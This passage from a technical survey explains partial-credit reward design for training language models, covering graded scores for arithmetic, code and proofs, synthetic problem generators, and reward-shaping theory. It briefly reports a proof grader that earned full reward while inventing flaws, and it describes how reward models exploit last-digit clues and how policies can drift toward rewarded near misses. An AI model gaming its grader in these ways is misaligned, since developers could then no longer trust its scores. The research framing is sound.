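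Reasoning steps can serve as the parts if a program has the correct steps to compare them with. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) studies tasks, including a scheduling problem, in which each instance has one best sequence of choices. If the submitted sequence matches the best one for its first $\ell$ choices out of $L$, the grade is $\ell/L$, minus a small penalty if the length is wrong. This takes little computation, but a mistake in the first choice loses the credit for all later ones. The method also needs a unique solution path. For example, someone could solve 17 × 24 + 9 as 340 + 68 + 9, but a rule that required 408 as the first result would give no credit for the first step.

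### The chance of finishing correctly

A partial solution can also get a grade for its prospects. If $y_{1:t}$ is the text written so far, the grade is

$$s_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x,\ y_{1:t}).$$

Math-Shepherd, a method for labelling reasoning steps, estimates a partial solution's chance of success by sampling several continuations and counting how many reach the correct answer. Suppose a policy is solving 17 × 24 + 9 and has written "17 × 24 = 408". If nine of ten continuations reach 417, the grade is 0.9. If the policy had written "24 + 9 = 33" instead, perhaps one continuation in ten would correct the mistake and reach 417, which gives a grade of 0.1.

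The alternative is to train a network to predict the probability. *CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training code-writing models with test results, estimates the chance that a program will pass, updating the estimate after every token. When a program passes the example tests, the system cuts it at the token with the highest estimate and has the policy write a new ending.

These grades depend on the policy as well as the text, because a policy that checks its own work will recover from more bad beginnings. They also give no partial credit once the answer is finished, so every wrong answer gets 0.

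### The four answers under different rules

The table applies several rules to the running example. The working is the same as before, with the mistake written as 408 + 9 = 418. The third column is 1 / (1 + number of mistakes).

| Answer | Numerical closeness, $e^{-2d}$ | Grade by number of mistakes | Expected steps completed | Calculations that are true | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
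| 417 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 418 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| 399 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 561 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

Numerical closeness scores 418 far above 561. Counting mistakes gives them the same score, since 561 results from a single mistake in the order of operations. Checking each written calculation puts 561 ahead, because 408 + 9 = 418 is the only false equation behind the four answers. This last rule gives 561 full marks, which makes it unsuitable for use alone. Right answers can also score differently under different rules. A rollout that writes 17 × 24 = 407 and then adds 10 reaches 417 with two mistakes, so it gets 1 for closeness but 1/3 for method.

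A grade can measure how close the answer is, how much of the work is correct, or how likely success is. A finished answer of 418 scores 0.995, 0.5 and 0 on those scales, and all three grades are correct. A model that fits one scale perfectly still doesn't estimate the others. The usual methods for converting closeness scores to probabilities after training only stretch or squeeze the scale, so they can't fix the order of the answers if closeness ranks them differently from probability of success.

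The rules also need different evidence. A program can score closeness from the final number alone, but it needs the working to grade mistakes or steps. If the rollout is just "561", the program can only guess what mistake led to it.

### Fixed levels in code and proofs

Some developers avoid continuous formulas and choose a few levels by hand. *CodeRL* gives a program one of four returns:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{it does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{it crashes when run} \\ -0.3 & \text{it runs but fails a test} \\ +1.0 & \text{it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

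Rescaled from 0 to 1, the four returns are 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 1. Their order follows the stages a program has to get through, but the spacing is a heuristic. A program that fails one test gets the same return as one that fails all of them.

*CodeRL* also trains a second network, the critic, to predict from a problem and a program which of the four outcomes will occur. The critic's probabilities determine how much each token of the program counts in the policy update. The critic resembles a learned reward model for graded outcomes, but it is a classifier trained with a cross-entropy loss over the four categories, not the numbers −1.0 to +1.0. Its training would be identical if the developers had chosen other values.

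*CodeScore* moved to regression a year later. Dong and colleagues ran each program on a large set of tests and trained a network, using squared error, to predict the share of tests the program would pass. A program scores 0 whether it crashes or runs but fails every test, so they gave the network a second output that predicts whether the program runs. The network was built on UniXcoder, a small model pretrained on code, and the main training set had 267,162 programs. Like the partial-credit recipe, *CodeScore* uses a regression loss, a graded target and a single numerical score. But its problems came from existing programming exercises instead of a generator, and it was designed to evaluate code-writing models, not to select their answers.

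The network learned the grade fairly well. Given only the problem and the program, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true share of tests passed on held-out programs, where 1 is a perfect match. CodeBLEU's correlation was 0.15, even with a reference solution to compare against. But only about 37 of the 33,395 programs in that test set pass every test, so the correlation almost entirely reflects how well the network ranks wrong programs. It gives little evidence of whether the network can pick out a correct program from a set of near misses, which best-of-N depends on.

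Proofs have no unit tests, and there the levels come from human judgement. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts applied this rubric to proofs that a model had written for competition problems. The team then trained a grader to write an analysis followed by a score $s'$, with the reward

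$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|),$$

where $s$ is the expert's grade and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The grader has no scalar head, so this work shares the graded targets with the recipe and little else.

Because this reward uses absolute error, the grader maximizes its expected reward by giving the median grade. Suppose the grader assigns a proof a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. Its expected reward is 0.6 for a score of 1, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0.4 for a score of 0. Squared error would instead train a scalar head to output the mean, 0.6. With absolute error, the grader gains nothing by using 0.5 to express doubt, so 0.5 can keep its meaning of "sound with minor errors".

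Shao and colleagues noticed that their grader could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the correct score, even if it invented the problems it described. They trained a second grader to check the first one's analyses, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's score. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

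### How far a near miss should fall below a right answer

Under exponential decay, an answer of 418 scores 0.005 lower than 417. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 can't preserve a difference that small, so best-of-N would choose between the two almost at random. Several schemes build in a wider gap. Qiu and colleagues give even the closest wrong formula less than 60 out of 100. In *CodeRL*, the gap between failing a test and passing them all is 65% of the reward range.

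Numerical rules can also cap the grades of wrong answers. If wrong answers receive $c \times e^{-2d}$ with $c = 0.6$, the grades for 418, 399 and 561 become 0.597, 0.550 and 0.301. The weight that Jha and Kumar put on wrong answers has the same purpose. A smaller $c$ also brings the grades of wrong answers closer together, which is a drawback because partial credit is meant to rank them.

The choice of $c$ also determines how a near miss compares with a chance of a right answer. When grades are averaged, a guaranteed near miss graded 0.6 is worth the same as a 60% chance of a right answer and a 40% chance of zero. A policy that can reach the right answer half the time would then score higher on average by always producing the near miss. Qiu and colleagues varied both constants in their formula and found the scores stable, but they were comparing finished models on a test, so no model was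 being trained to exploit the formula.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a more selective rule for one calculus problem whose answer is 117. A solver who does all the calculus correctly but overlooks an overlap at the origin gets 118, so the rule gives exactly 118 a grade of 0.6. Every other wrong answer is graded on its working. Exponential decay would give both 118 and 116 a grade of 0.983, though no comparable reasoning leads to 116. The selective rule gives credit for an answer that results from a known mistake, rather than for being numerically close. That seems to me a better definition of a near miss, but somebody has to work out the likely mistakes for each problem. The scheme also subtracts 0.3 when a rollout repeats itself without reaching the answer, because policies that earn credit for early steps often repeat those steps.

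### Credit for format

Some partial credit depends only on the answer's format. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that is a number, and 0 for anything else. All three wrong answers to the sum would get 0.1. This helps a policy that doesn't yet finish with a number, but adds no information once it does.

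Developers can add the format grade to the accuracy grade or multiply the two. *M2-Reasoning* adds them, with up to 1 for each, so on its mathematics questions a wrong answer inside the required tags scores 1, the same as a right answer without them. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics students, multiplies them, as Shao and colleagues do. An answer with an accuracy grade of zero then scores zero, whatever its format.

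Correct answers can also lose credit for their format. *Aryabhata 2* gives 0.5 on a multiple-choice question when the model states the right value but the wrong option label. *MC-GRPO* (2026), a study of training with few rollouts, gives intermediate credit to a correct number written in a different form, such as 417.0. If a dataset mixes these grades with grades for closeness, a target of 0.5 can belong to a right answer that is badly presented or to a wrong answer that is close. The reward model then has to predict both kinds of grade with one number, and presentation is probably easier to learn. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) keeps separate rewards for format, syntax and similarity to a reference, and describes the format reward as a basic requirement that doesn't improve the model's coding by itself. Keeping the grades in separate columns until they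 have to be combined at least lets developers see which one the reward model has learned.

### How many levels a checker can justify

A finer scale is useful only if the checker is precise enough to separate its levels. Thirteen unit tests allow fourteen grades. If the tests were a random sample of everything a program should handle, a program that works on half of all inputs would pass half of them on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/13}$, or 0.14. That is nearly the difference between passing six tests and passing eight, so most differences between neighbouring grades mean little. With 181 tests, the standard error falls to 0.04.

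In Dong and colleagues' data, a trained network graded better than the original tests only where those tests were poor. Their main set came with about 13 tests per problem, which they extended to an average of 181. The share passed on the original tests had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the share passed on the extended ones, while the network reached 0.65 without running anything. On an easier set of problems, the correlation was 0.70 for eight original tests and 0.62 for the network, which had never trained on that set.

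Scoring by numerical closeness gives a false sense of precision. A program can compute scores of 0.995 and 0.917 for the answers 418 and 399, to any number of decimal places, but the difference doesn't show that one solver understood the sum better. If the developers care about method, the evidence may support only two or three levels based on the type of mistake.

Shao and colleagues used only three score levels, but assigning them automatically still required repeated judgements. Their procedure collects several analyses of each proof and selects the ones that give the lowest score. Other model runs then check whether the faults those analyses report are real. If enough of the analyses are confirmed, the proof gets that lowest score, and if no analysis finds a genuine fault, it gets 1. The remaining proofs are sent to human experts or dropped from the dataset.

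## Generating graded examples from synthetic problems

Synthetic problems take much less work to grade than proofs, which need experts or repeated model judgements because nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are. A program that generates the problem 17 × 24 + 9 can also compute the answer, 417. If it generates wrong answers too, it can record the mistake behind each one. However, programmed mistakes follow patterns, and a reward model can learn to spot those patterns without learning to check the arithmetic.

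### From a template to a graded example

A typical pipeline has seven steps:

1. The developer writes a *template*, a problem with blanks in it, such as $a \times b + c$.
2. A program fills the blanks with random numbers from chosen ranges, here 17, 24 and 9.
3. The program computes the right answer, 417.
4. A policy or another program supplies wrong answers.
5. A grading rule scores every answer.
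6. The developer adds or removes answers until every grade is well represented.
7. The developer divides the problems into training and test sets.

Computing the right answer with code seems to work better than asking a language model for it. *ReSyn* compared three ways of rewarding a 7-billion-parameter policy on synthetic puzzles. A language model either wrote code to check answers, wrote code to compute a reference answer, or worked out the reference answer in words. The untrained policy scored 65.9% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. Both methods that used code raised that to about 75%, while the method without code raised it to 68.8%. On a harder edition of the same test, the three trained policies scored within half a point of one another. These were policies, not reward models, but a reward model trained on incorrect reference answers would presumably be less accurate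 too.

### What existing generators provide

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of just over 100 problem generators, each with its own checker. The tasks range from algebra and arithmetic to logic puzzles and small sudokus. The user picks a task, a number of problems and a random seed. Some tasks, such as Rubik's Cube, have many correct solutions, so the checkers run a procedure to verify a solution, according to the library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

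Each generator has settings for difficulty, structure and style. For example, the easy setting of an arithmetic task called chain_sum has 2 to 6 terms of 1 to 4 digits, and the hard setting has 5 to 8 terms of 4 to 6 digits. Style settings change details such as variable names and number formats without making the problem harder. Developers can also raise the difficulty during training. In one experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues started a policy on spelling three-letter words backwards and lengthened the words whenever its success rate passed 70%. It learned faster than a policy trained on all lengths at once, and ended up better even on the longest words.

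The Reasoning Gym library allows partial credit. According to Hugging Face's guide *Reasoning Gym Environment*, a right answer scores 1.0 and a wrong one can score anything from 0.0 to 1.0, depending on the task. Each task has its own scoring function, so a 0.5 on one task may not mean the same as a 0.5 on another. A developer who wants to train one reward model on many of these tasks has to read the scoring functions first.

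Many of the generators also record how they built a problem, which helps in making nearly correct answers. The entry for "Find the prime factorization of 656" stores the factors 2, 2, 2, 2 and 41. A program could delete one of the 2s to create an answer with a known mistake.

Some tasks will eventually repeat problems, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two generated problems are identical. With its default settings, the prime factorization task draws a number from 2 to 1,000, which allows only 999 different problems. A large test set made with a fresh seed would repeat many of the training problems, so the developer still has to remove duplicates.

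*ReSyn* uses a language model to write the generators themselves. For each of about 100 keywords, such as "topological sort" and "interval scheduling", the model wrote eight *environments*, each consisting of a problem generator, a question template and a checker. It then reviewed the code and the questions, and revised the ones that failed. Finally, it tried to solve problems at five levels of difficulty. *ReSyn* kept an environment only if the model's success rate fell significantly as the level rose, which removed tasks that were trivial or impossible at every level. The remaining 418 environments supplied 16,000 training problems.

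*ReSyn* scores every answer 0 or 1. One of its environments asks for the path across a grid of numbers with the smallest sum, moving only right or down. In the published example, the smallest sum is 24. Answers of 25 and 23 both score 0, even though 25 is the sum of a real path slightly worse than the best and no path sums to 23. A developer who wanted graded labels would have to decide whether that difference deserves credit, then rewrite the checker for this environment and hundreds of others.

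Other collections are about as broad. *TRON* (2026) has 520 environments for problems with images, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) is a varied text collection whose scoring functions can serve as rewards. Generators like these supply problems, correct answers and a score for any answer, but the developer still has to find wrong answers worth scoring.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The obvious source of wrong answers is a policy, because its outputs include the kinds of mistakes that the reward model will have to score in use, even ones that no developer would think of. But a good policy makes few mistakes on easy problems. Stojanovski and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.7% on an arithmetic task before any training on the library. If a policy gets 98% of its sums right, a hundred rollouts produce two wrong answers on average, and those two may well be the same.

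Sampled answers can also be mislabelled, because checkers make errors and flawed reasoning sometimes reaches a correct answer. To limit this, *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had a model judge each solution several times and used the solution only if more than half of the judgements agreed with the checker. This filtering doesn't help with grading by type of mistake, where the program still has to guess how a policy arrived at its answer.

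When a program introduces the mistakes itself, the location of each one is known. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) applies this method to formal logic. The program starts with a correct chain of deductions and corrupts one step. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the correct step concludes that the second is true, and the corrupted step concludes that it is false. The program then recomputes all the later steps from the false conclusion, so that the rest of the argument is consistent with the mistake. For most error types, it also checks whether the corrupted conclusion follows from the earlier steps anyway, and discards the example if it does.

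To avoid accidental clues, Chi and Wang translated the right and wrong versions into English with the same names, background story and phrasing, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning. They used 11 types of error and adjusted the number of examples of each, because some were much easier to generate than others. The most common type still made up 18.1% of the 20,000 training examples, and the rarest 2.9%.

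Chi and Wang's reward model rates each step as right or wrong by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two words. Like the partial-credit recipe, it uses programmed mistakes, but it doesn't use graded targets or a scalar head. When it picked one of eight solutions on seven logic tests, the average score was 0.591, against 0.528 for the same 8-billion-parameter backbone without this training and 0.574 for a majority vote. A comparison model trained on other step-by-step data reached 0.575, but it differed in more than the source of its mistakes, so the result doesn't show which source is better. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss errors that language models make in open-ended reasoning.

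Even after careful matching, some clues to which chain is wrong can remain. In one of Chi and Wang's published pairs, the wrong chain skips a necessary deduction, so it has six steps where the correct chain has seven. The difference in length matters little for a model that judges one step at a time, but a reward model that rates whole answers could learn to give short chains lower scores if enough of the errors were skipped steps.

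### A clue in the last digit

Wrong answers can be much easier to spot in the running example. Suppose the program always draws an even number for $b$ and an odd number for $c$, as in 17 × 24 + 9, and makes every wrong answer by adding or subtracting 1. All the right answers are then odd and all the wrong ones even. A reward model could label 417 correct and 418 incorrect from the last digit, without reading the problem.

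Drawing odd and even numbers at random removes that clue but leaves a similar one. The last digit of the right answer depends only on the last digits in the problem. Here 7 × 4 + 9 is 37, so the answer must end in 7 and 418 must be wrong. The reward model now has to read the problem, but it can still reject 418 without working out the product, 408. An answer of 407 would pass this check, because an error of ten doesn't change the last digit. Programmed mistakes should therefore include some that the simplest checks can't catch.

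Combining program-generated and policy-written examples is a reasonable compromise, as long as the source doesn't predict the grade. If a program made all the near misses and a policy wrote everything else, the reward model could learn to recognise the program's style and give any answer in that style a near-miss score of 0.6.

### Balancing grades within each problem

Grades need some balancing across the whole dataset because otherwise the rarest grade, such as the few fully correct programs in Dong and colleagues' data, has almost no influence on the loss. But a reward model can still learn the wrong pattern from a dataset that is balanced overall.

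Suppose half the problems are easy sums, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard ones, with 10% right. A model can ignore the answers and output 0.9 for every easy problem and 0.1 for every hard one. Its squared error of 0.09 looks good next to the 0.25 of a model that always outputs 0.5, but the first model gives every answer to a problem the same score. It is therefore useless for best-of-N, and GRPO, which subtracts the mean score for each problem, would reduce all its scores to zero. If each problem has the same mix of grades, difficulty no longer predicts the grade, and the model can reduce its loss only by using the answers.

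Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) select for something similar in *SynCo*, but for a different purpose. They train one language model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them. The solver attempts each problem several times, and the writer's reward is highest when some attempts succeed and others fail. Because a language model also writes the answer key, the system rejects malformed, inconsistent and duplicate problems, and can check the key by having the problem solved independently. Training the writer this way raised the solver's average on eight mathematics tests from 75.9%, with a fixed writer, to 78.7%.

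*SynCo* scores every attempt 0 or 1, so a problem counts as mixed if it has at least one right and one wrong attempt. Graded data also needs near misses, which a policy may never produce if it either solves a problem or gets it badly wrong. Keeping only the mixed problems also removes the hardest ones, where partial credit is supposed to help most. Adding programmed answers to those problems keeps them in the dataset.

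Balancing changes what the output means. If the developer sets the share of right answers to a quarter, the average grade the model gives to answers it can't tell apart reflects that choice, not how often the policy is right.

### New numbers and new templates

The simplest way to make a test set is to hold back some of the generated problems. A reward model trained on 17 × 24 + 9 and thousands of similar problems is then tested on 31 × 46 + 8. This checks that it hasn't just memorised the answers. But any shortcut that works for this template in training also works in the test. A model that checks only last digits would do equally well on both sets, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it can multiply.

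*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how limited such a split can be. Its language-model experiment combines 16 small rule tables with 64 input strings to make 1,024 tasks: 608 for training, 208 for calibration and 208 for testing. Each combination appears in only one part, but the parts share rule tables, with an average of 38 training tasks per table. The test therefore covers only rules and inputs that the model has already seen, in new combinations, as the paper acknowledges.

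A split by template holds out whole types of problem. Stojanovski and colleagues applied this stricter test to policies by training a small model on several tasks in one subject and testing it on a different task in the same subject. Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and rose 11.7 points to 16.7% in algebra. Each test had only 50 problems, so the smallest gain, 2 points on pattern puzzles, amounts to about one problem.

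What counts as a new template is partly a matter of judgement. Reasoning Gym has separate tasks called chain_sum and decimal_chain_sum, but they differ in little more than the decimal point, so training on one and testing on the other would be a weak test of generalization. In the running example, $c + a \times b$ is hardly a new template for a model trained on $a \times b + c$.

Splitting the data by template also can't reveal clues introduced by the program that generates the mistakes. If every wrong answer in every template is off by ten, the new templates will contain the same clue. Testing for such clues requires wrong answers from another source, such as a policy.

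More templates may help in training as well. *ReSyn* held the training set at about 16,000 problems and varied the number of environments. The policy scored 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard with 400 environments of 40 problems each, 69.9% with 100 environments, and 71.2% with 25. The higher score with 25 environments than with 100 suggests that the choice of environments, or chance, also affects the results.

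### An illustrative dataset

The untested specification below illustrates these points. It fills four templates with the same three numbers. Each answer is just a number, so the reward model has to do the arithmetic. The table shows the possible answers for 17, 24 and 9, with their grades in the headings.

| Problem | Right (1) | Slip of ten (0.6) | Wrong sign (0.3) | Wrong order (0.3) | Both mistakes (0) |
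|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 + 9 | 417 | 407 or 427 | 399 | 561 | 255 |
| 17 × 24 − 9 | 399 | 389 or 409 | 417 | 255 | 561 |
| 17 × (24 + 9) | 561 | 551 or 571 | 255 | 417 | 399 |
| 17 × (24 − 9) | 255 | 245 or 265 | 561 | 399 | 417 |

A wrong sign means adding instead of subtracting, or the reverse. A wrong order means ignoring the brackets, or calculating as if there were brackets when there are none. These mistakes turn each problem into one of the other three, so 417 is the right answer to the first problem and a wrong answer to the others. A reward model can therefore infer little about an answer's grade from the number alone. Problems with brackets still provide one clue, because their right answers are always multiples of $a$. A slip of ten turns 561 into 571, which isn't a multiple of 17.

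The program draws $a$ from 11 to 49, $b$ from 12 to 99, and $c$ from 2 to 9 but never 5, which allows 24,024 sets of three numbers. It leaves out 5 because if $c$ were 5, a wrong sign would shift the answers to the first two problems by exactly ten, and one number would have two grades. Each problem gets four answers, one at each grade. The program picks the direction of the slip at random. For the 0.3 answer, it randomly picks either the wrong sign or the wrong order and uses that choice for all four problems, so that the pattern in the table holds. Each set of numbers produces 16 graded examples.

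| Part | Problems | Wrong answers from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 number sets, four templates | program | 80,000 |
| Validation | 500 new number sets, same templates | program | 8,000 |
| Test on new numbers | 500 new number sets, same templates | program | 8,000 |
| Test on new templates | 500 new number sets, four new templates | program | 8,000 |
| Test on sampled answers | 1,000 problems from the two tests above | policy, 8 rollouts each | 8,000 |

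All 16 examples from one set of numbers stay in the same part of the data. Otherwise 561 could appear in training as a wrong answer to 17 × 24 + 9 and in a test as the right answer to 17 × (24 + 9). The new templates add a fourth number $d$, drawn from 2 to 9: $a \times b + c \times d$, $a \times b - c \times d$, $a \times (b + c) \times d$ and $a \times (b - c) \times d$. The same mistakes turn these four templates into one another, and the program discards any problem for which two of its answers are equal. Answers sampled from a policy get only a right-or-wrong label, because they may not match any of the listed mistakes.

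The average grade is 0.475, and a model that always outputs it has a squared error of 0.137. The developer can use this error as a baseline for two quick checks before the main training run. A model trained on the problems without the answers can't do better than 0.137, since every problem has the same four grades. A model trained on the answers without the problems should also have an error close to 0.137, and a clearly lower error would mean that the grades can be predicted from the numbers alone.

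The developer should separately measure how often the reward model ranks the right answer above an answer that is off by ten, because a low error in the main run isn't enough either. A model that checks only last digits would cut the error by more than half but still couldn't tell 417 from 407.

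## Theory: what partial credit does to the learning signal

A reward model that fitted this dataset's grades perfectly would score 407 at 0.6 and 417 at 1. A policy trained on those scores can learn from near misses even if it never reaches 417, but training may also make 407 more common at the expense of 417. Theory gives some idea of when each effect is stronger, although most of it assumes exact scores, which a reward model doesn't provide.

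### When every rollout scores zero

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts on a hard problem and all of them are wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring gives each a 0, so the *gradient*, the direction and size of the change to the policy's parameters, is zero. Now suppose the second rollout is a near miss graded 0.5.

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
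| Minus the average, 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, 0.217 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Training now makes the near miss more probable and the other three answers less probable. A grade of 0.01 would have produced the same last row, because the division removes the scale. The size of the grade matters when the group also contains a right answer. With scores of 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, the near miss is above the average of 0.375, so training reinforces it along with the right answer, whereas right-or-wrong scores would have made it less probable.

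If a policy is right 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no right answer, and under right-or-wrong scoring those groups give a zero gradient. Sampling 96 rollouts per group lowers that share to 38% but takes twelve times as much compute. Partial credit can create score differences within a group using less compute, provided that the wrong answers earn different grades, since a group of four near misses that all score 0.5 also gives a zero gradient.

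The problem extends beyond GRPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a mainly theoretical study from Princeton, shows that, for a simple kind of policy, the gradient can't be larger than the standard deviation of the policy's scores times a measure of how varied its answers are. A policy that is right once in 10,000 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.01 under right-or-wrong scoring. If 30% of its answers are near misses worth 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.23. That allows a much larger gradient, but the gradient may point towards more near misses instead of more right answers.

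### Two policies and their average scores

Take one policy that is right 40% of the time and otherwise worthless, and another that is right 10% of the time and nearly right 80% of the time. With near misses worth 0.5, their average scores are

$$0.4 \times 1 = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.50.$$

Training on these scores favors the second policy, and the same is true for any near-miss grade above 0.375. With four attempts and a checker to pick among them, the first policy would produce at least one right answer 87% of the time and the second 34%.

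With partial credit, the best possible policy still always answers correctly, as long as a right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. A policy's average score on a problem is a weighted average of the scores of its answers, so it reaches 1 only if the policy is always right. This argument assumes that some setting of the parameters makes the policy always right and that training finds it.

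A small model may fail the first condition. It might be able to either estimate products well or calculate them exactly some of the time, but not both. The best policy available to it could then be to estimate. Early in training, even a capable model can fail the second condition, because each update depends on the answers it currently gives. If it gives 418 far more often than 417, the updates mostly concern 418.

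### Rewards that leave the ranking of policies unchanged

Researchers met the same difficulty in other kinds of reinforcement learning long before language models. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), recount a 1998 case in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but was not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

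Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides explain, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Let $s$ be the current state, which for a language model is the problem and the text so far, and $s'$ the next state. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

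The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards and can be 1 for short tasks. Under the theorem's conditions, the added reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The cyclist gains potential on the way towards the goal and loses it on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing extra when $\gamma$ is 1. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added transition reward can change the best policy in some environment.

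The reason is that the potentials cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards for an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and then stops. If $U$ is the original total, the new total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every attempt at the problem. The middle term depends on where the attempt ends, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero at every ending.

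The chance of finishing correctly is a natural choice of potential for written solutions. Suppose this chance is 0.6 before the policy starts on 17 × 24 + 9, 0.9 after it writes 17 × 24 = 408, and 0.1 after it writes 24 + 9 = 33. With $\gamma = 1$, three rollouts earn the following rewards.

| Rollout | Added at first step | Added at last step | Checker's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, then 417 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
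| 408, then 418 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 33, then 561 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |

The correct first step earns an immediate reward and the mistaken one a penalty. Each rollout's total is still the checker's reward minus 0.6, so the two wrong rollouts receive the same total.

The theorem doesn't cover a fixed bonus for a wrong final answer, because such a bonus amounts to giving some endings a potential above zero. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the first ending earns $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the best policy changes whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. A near-miss grade below 1 is too small to change the best unrestricted policy on a sum, but it can still reorder the policies below it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that potential-based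 rewards add the same constant to every policy's average score on a problem. They would therefore keep the policy that is right 40% of the time ahead of the one that is right 10% of the time.

This protection severely limits partial credit for complete answers. If the whole answer counts as one step, the added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every answer to the same question, and a method that subtracts the group's average reward cancels it. Potentials can help only when the training algorithm assigns credit to separate steps.

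The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a badly chosen potential can slow learning by any amount. But Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance to a goal or on completed subgoals greatly reduced learning time. The ideal potential is the best policy's expected future reward, which nobody knows in advance. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which gives step-level feedback on formal proofs, therefore treats the theorem as a guide to what good feedback looks like and claims no guarantee from it.

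Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that trains alongside the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites an extension of the theorem to changing potentials. Both positions are defensible, because the shaping terms still cancel under a changing potential if each state's potential is the same when the policy enters the state as when it leaves. Scoring a whole rollout with one version of $\Phi$ meets that condition.

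### How a common near miss can trap a policy

Shang and colleagues study what happens during training rather than which policy is best at the end. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the developers want, from the proxy reward used in training. They then classify the differences between the two by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. The examples in the last column apply their categories to answers graded from 0 to 1.

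| Effect | Error in the proxy reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | an answer's score is wrong but below the policy's starting average | 561 scores 0.1 instead of 0 when the average is 0.3 |
| Benign | the policy almost never gives the misgraded answer | an answer of 12 scores 0.9 |
| Beneficial | a common answer of middling quality scores too low | a proof with a small gap, truly worth 0.5, scores 0 |
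| Harmful | a bad answer scores above the best one | 418 scores above 417 |
| Harmful | a common bad answer gets a middling score | 418 scores 0.5 |

If only a right answer has value, giving partial credit for a wrong sum falls in the last row. If near misses have some real value, as they might for proofs, withholding partial credit from them is an error, but it falls in the third row and can speed up learning. The same calculation explains both rows.

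In the basic version of their model, the policy answers a single problem by choosing from a finite list. Each answer $y$ has a raw score, or *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $\pi(y)$. The answers have unrelated features, so reinforcing one doesn't directly change another's logit. Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, and each logit changes at the rate

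$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare answer that is much better.

One of their simulations has five answers. The right one has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 50%, and the other three have −1 and 15% each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mediocre reward would be 0.9. Because the average reward starts at 0, each answer's logit initially changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward. This rate is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the right answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster that, after the softmax, the right answer's probability falls at first. The policy concentrated on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time.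 When the mediocre answer's reward was −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the right answer. The delay grew as the right answer's starting probability fell from 15% to 5%, and training on sampled answers gave similar results.

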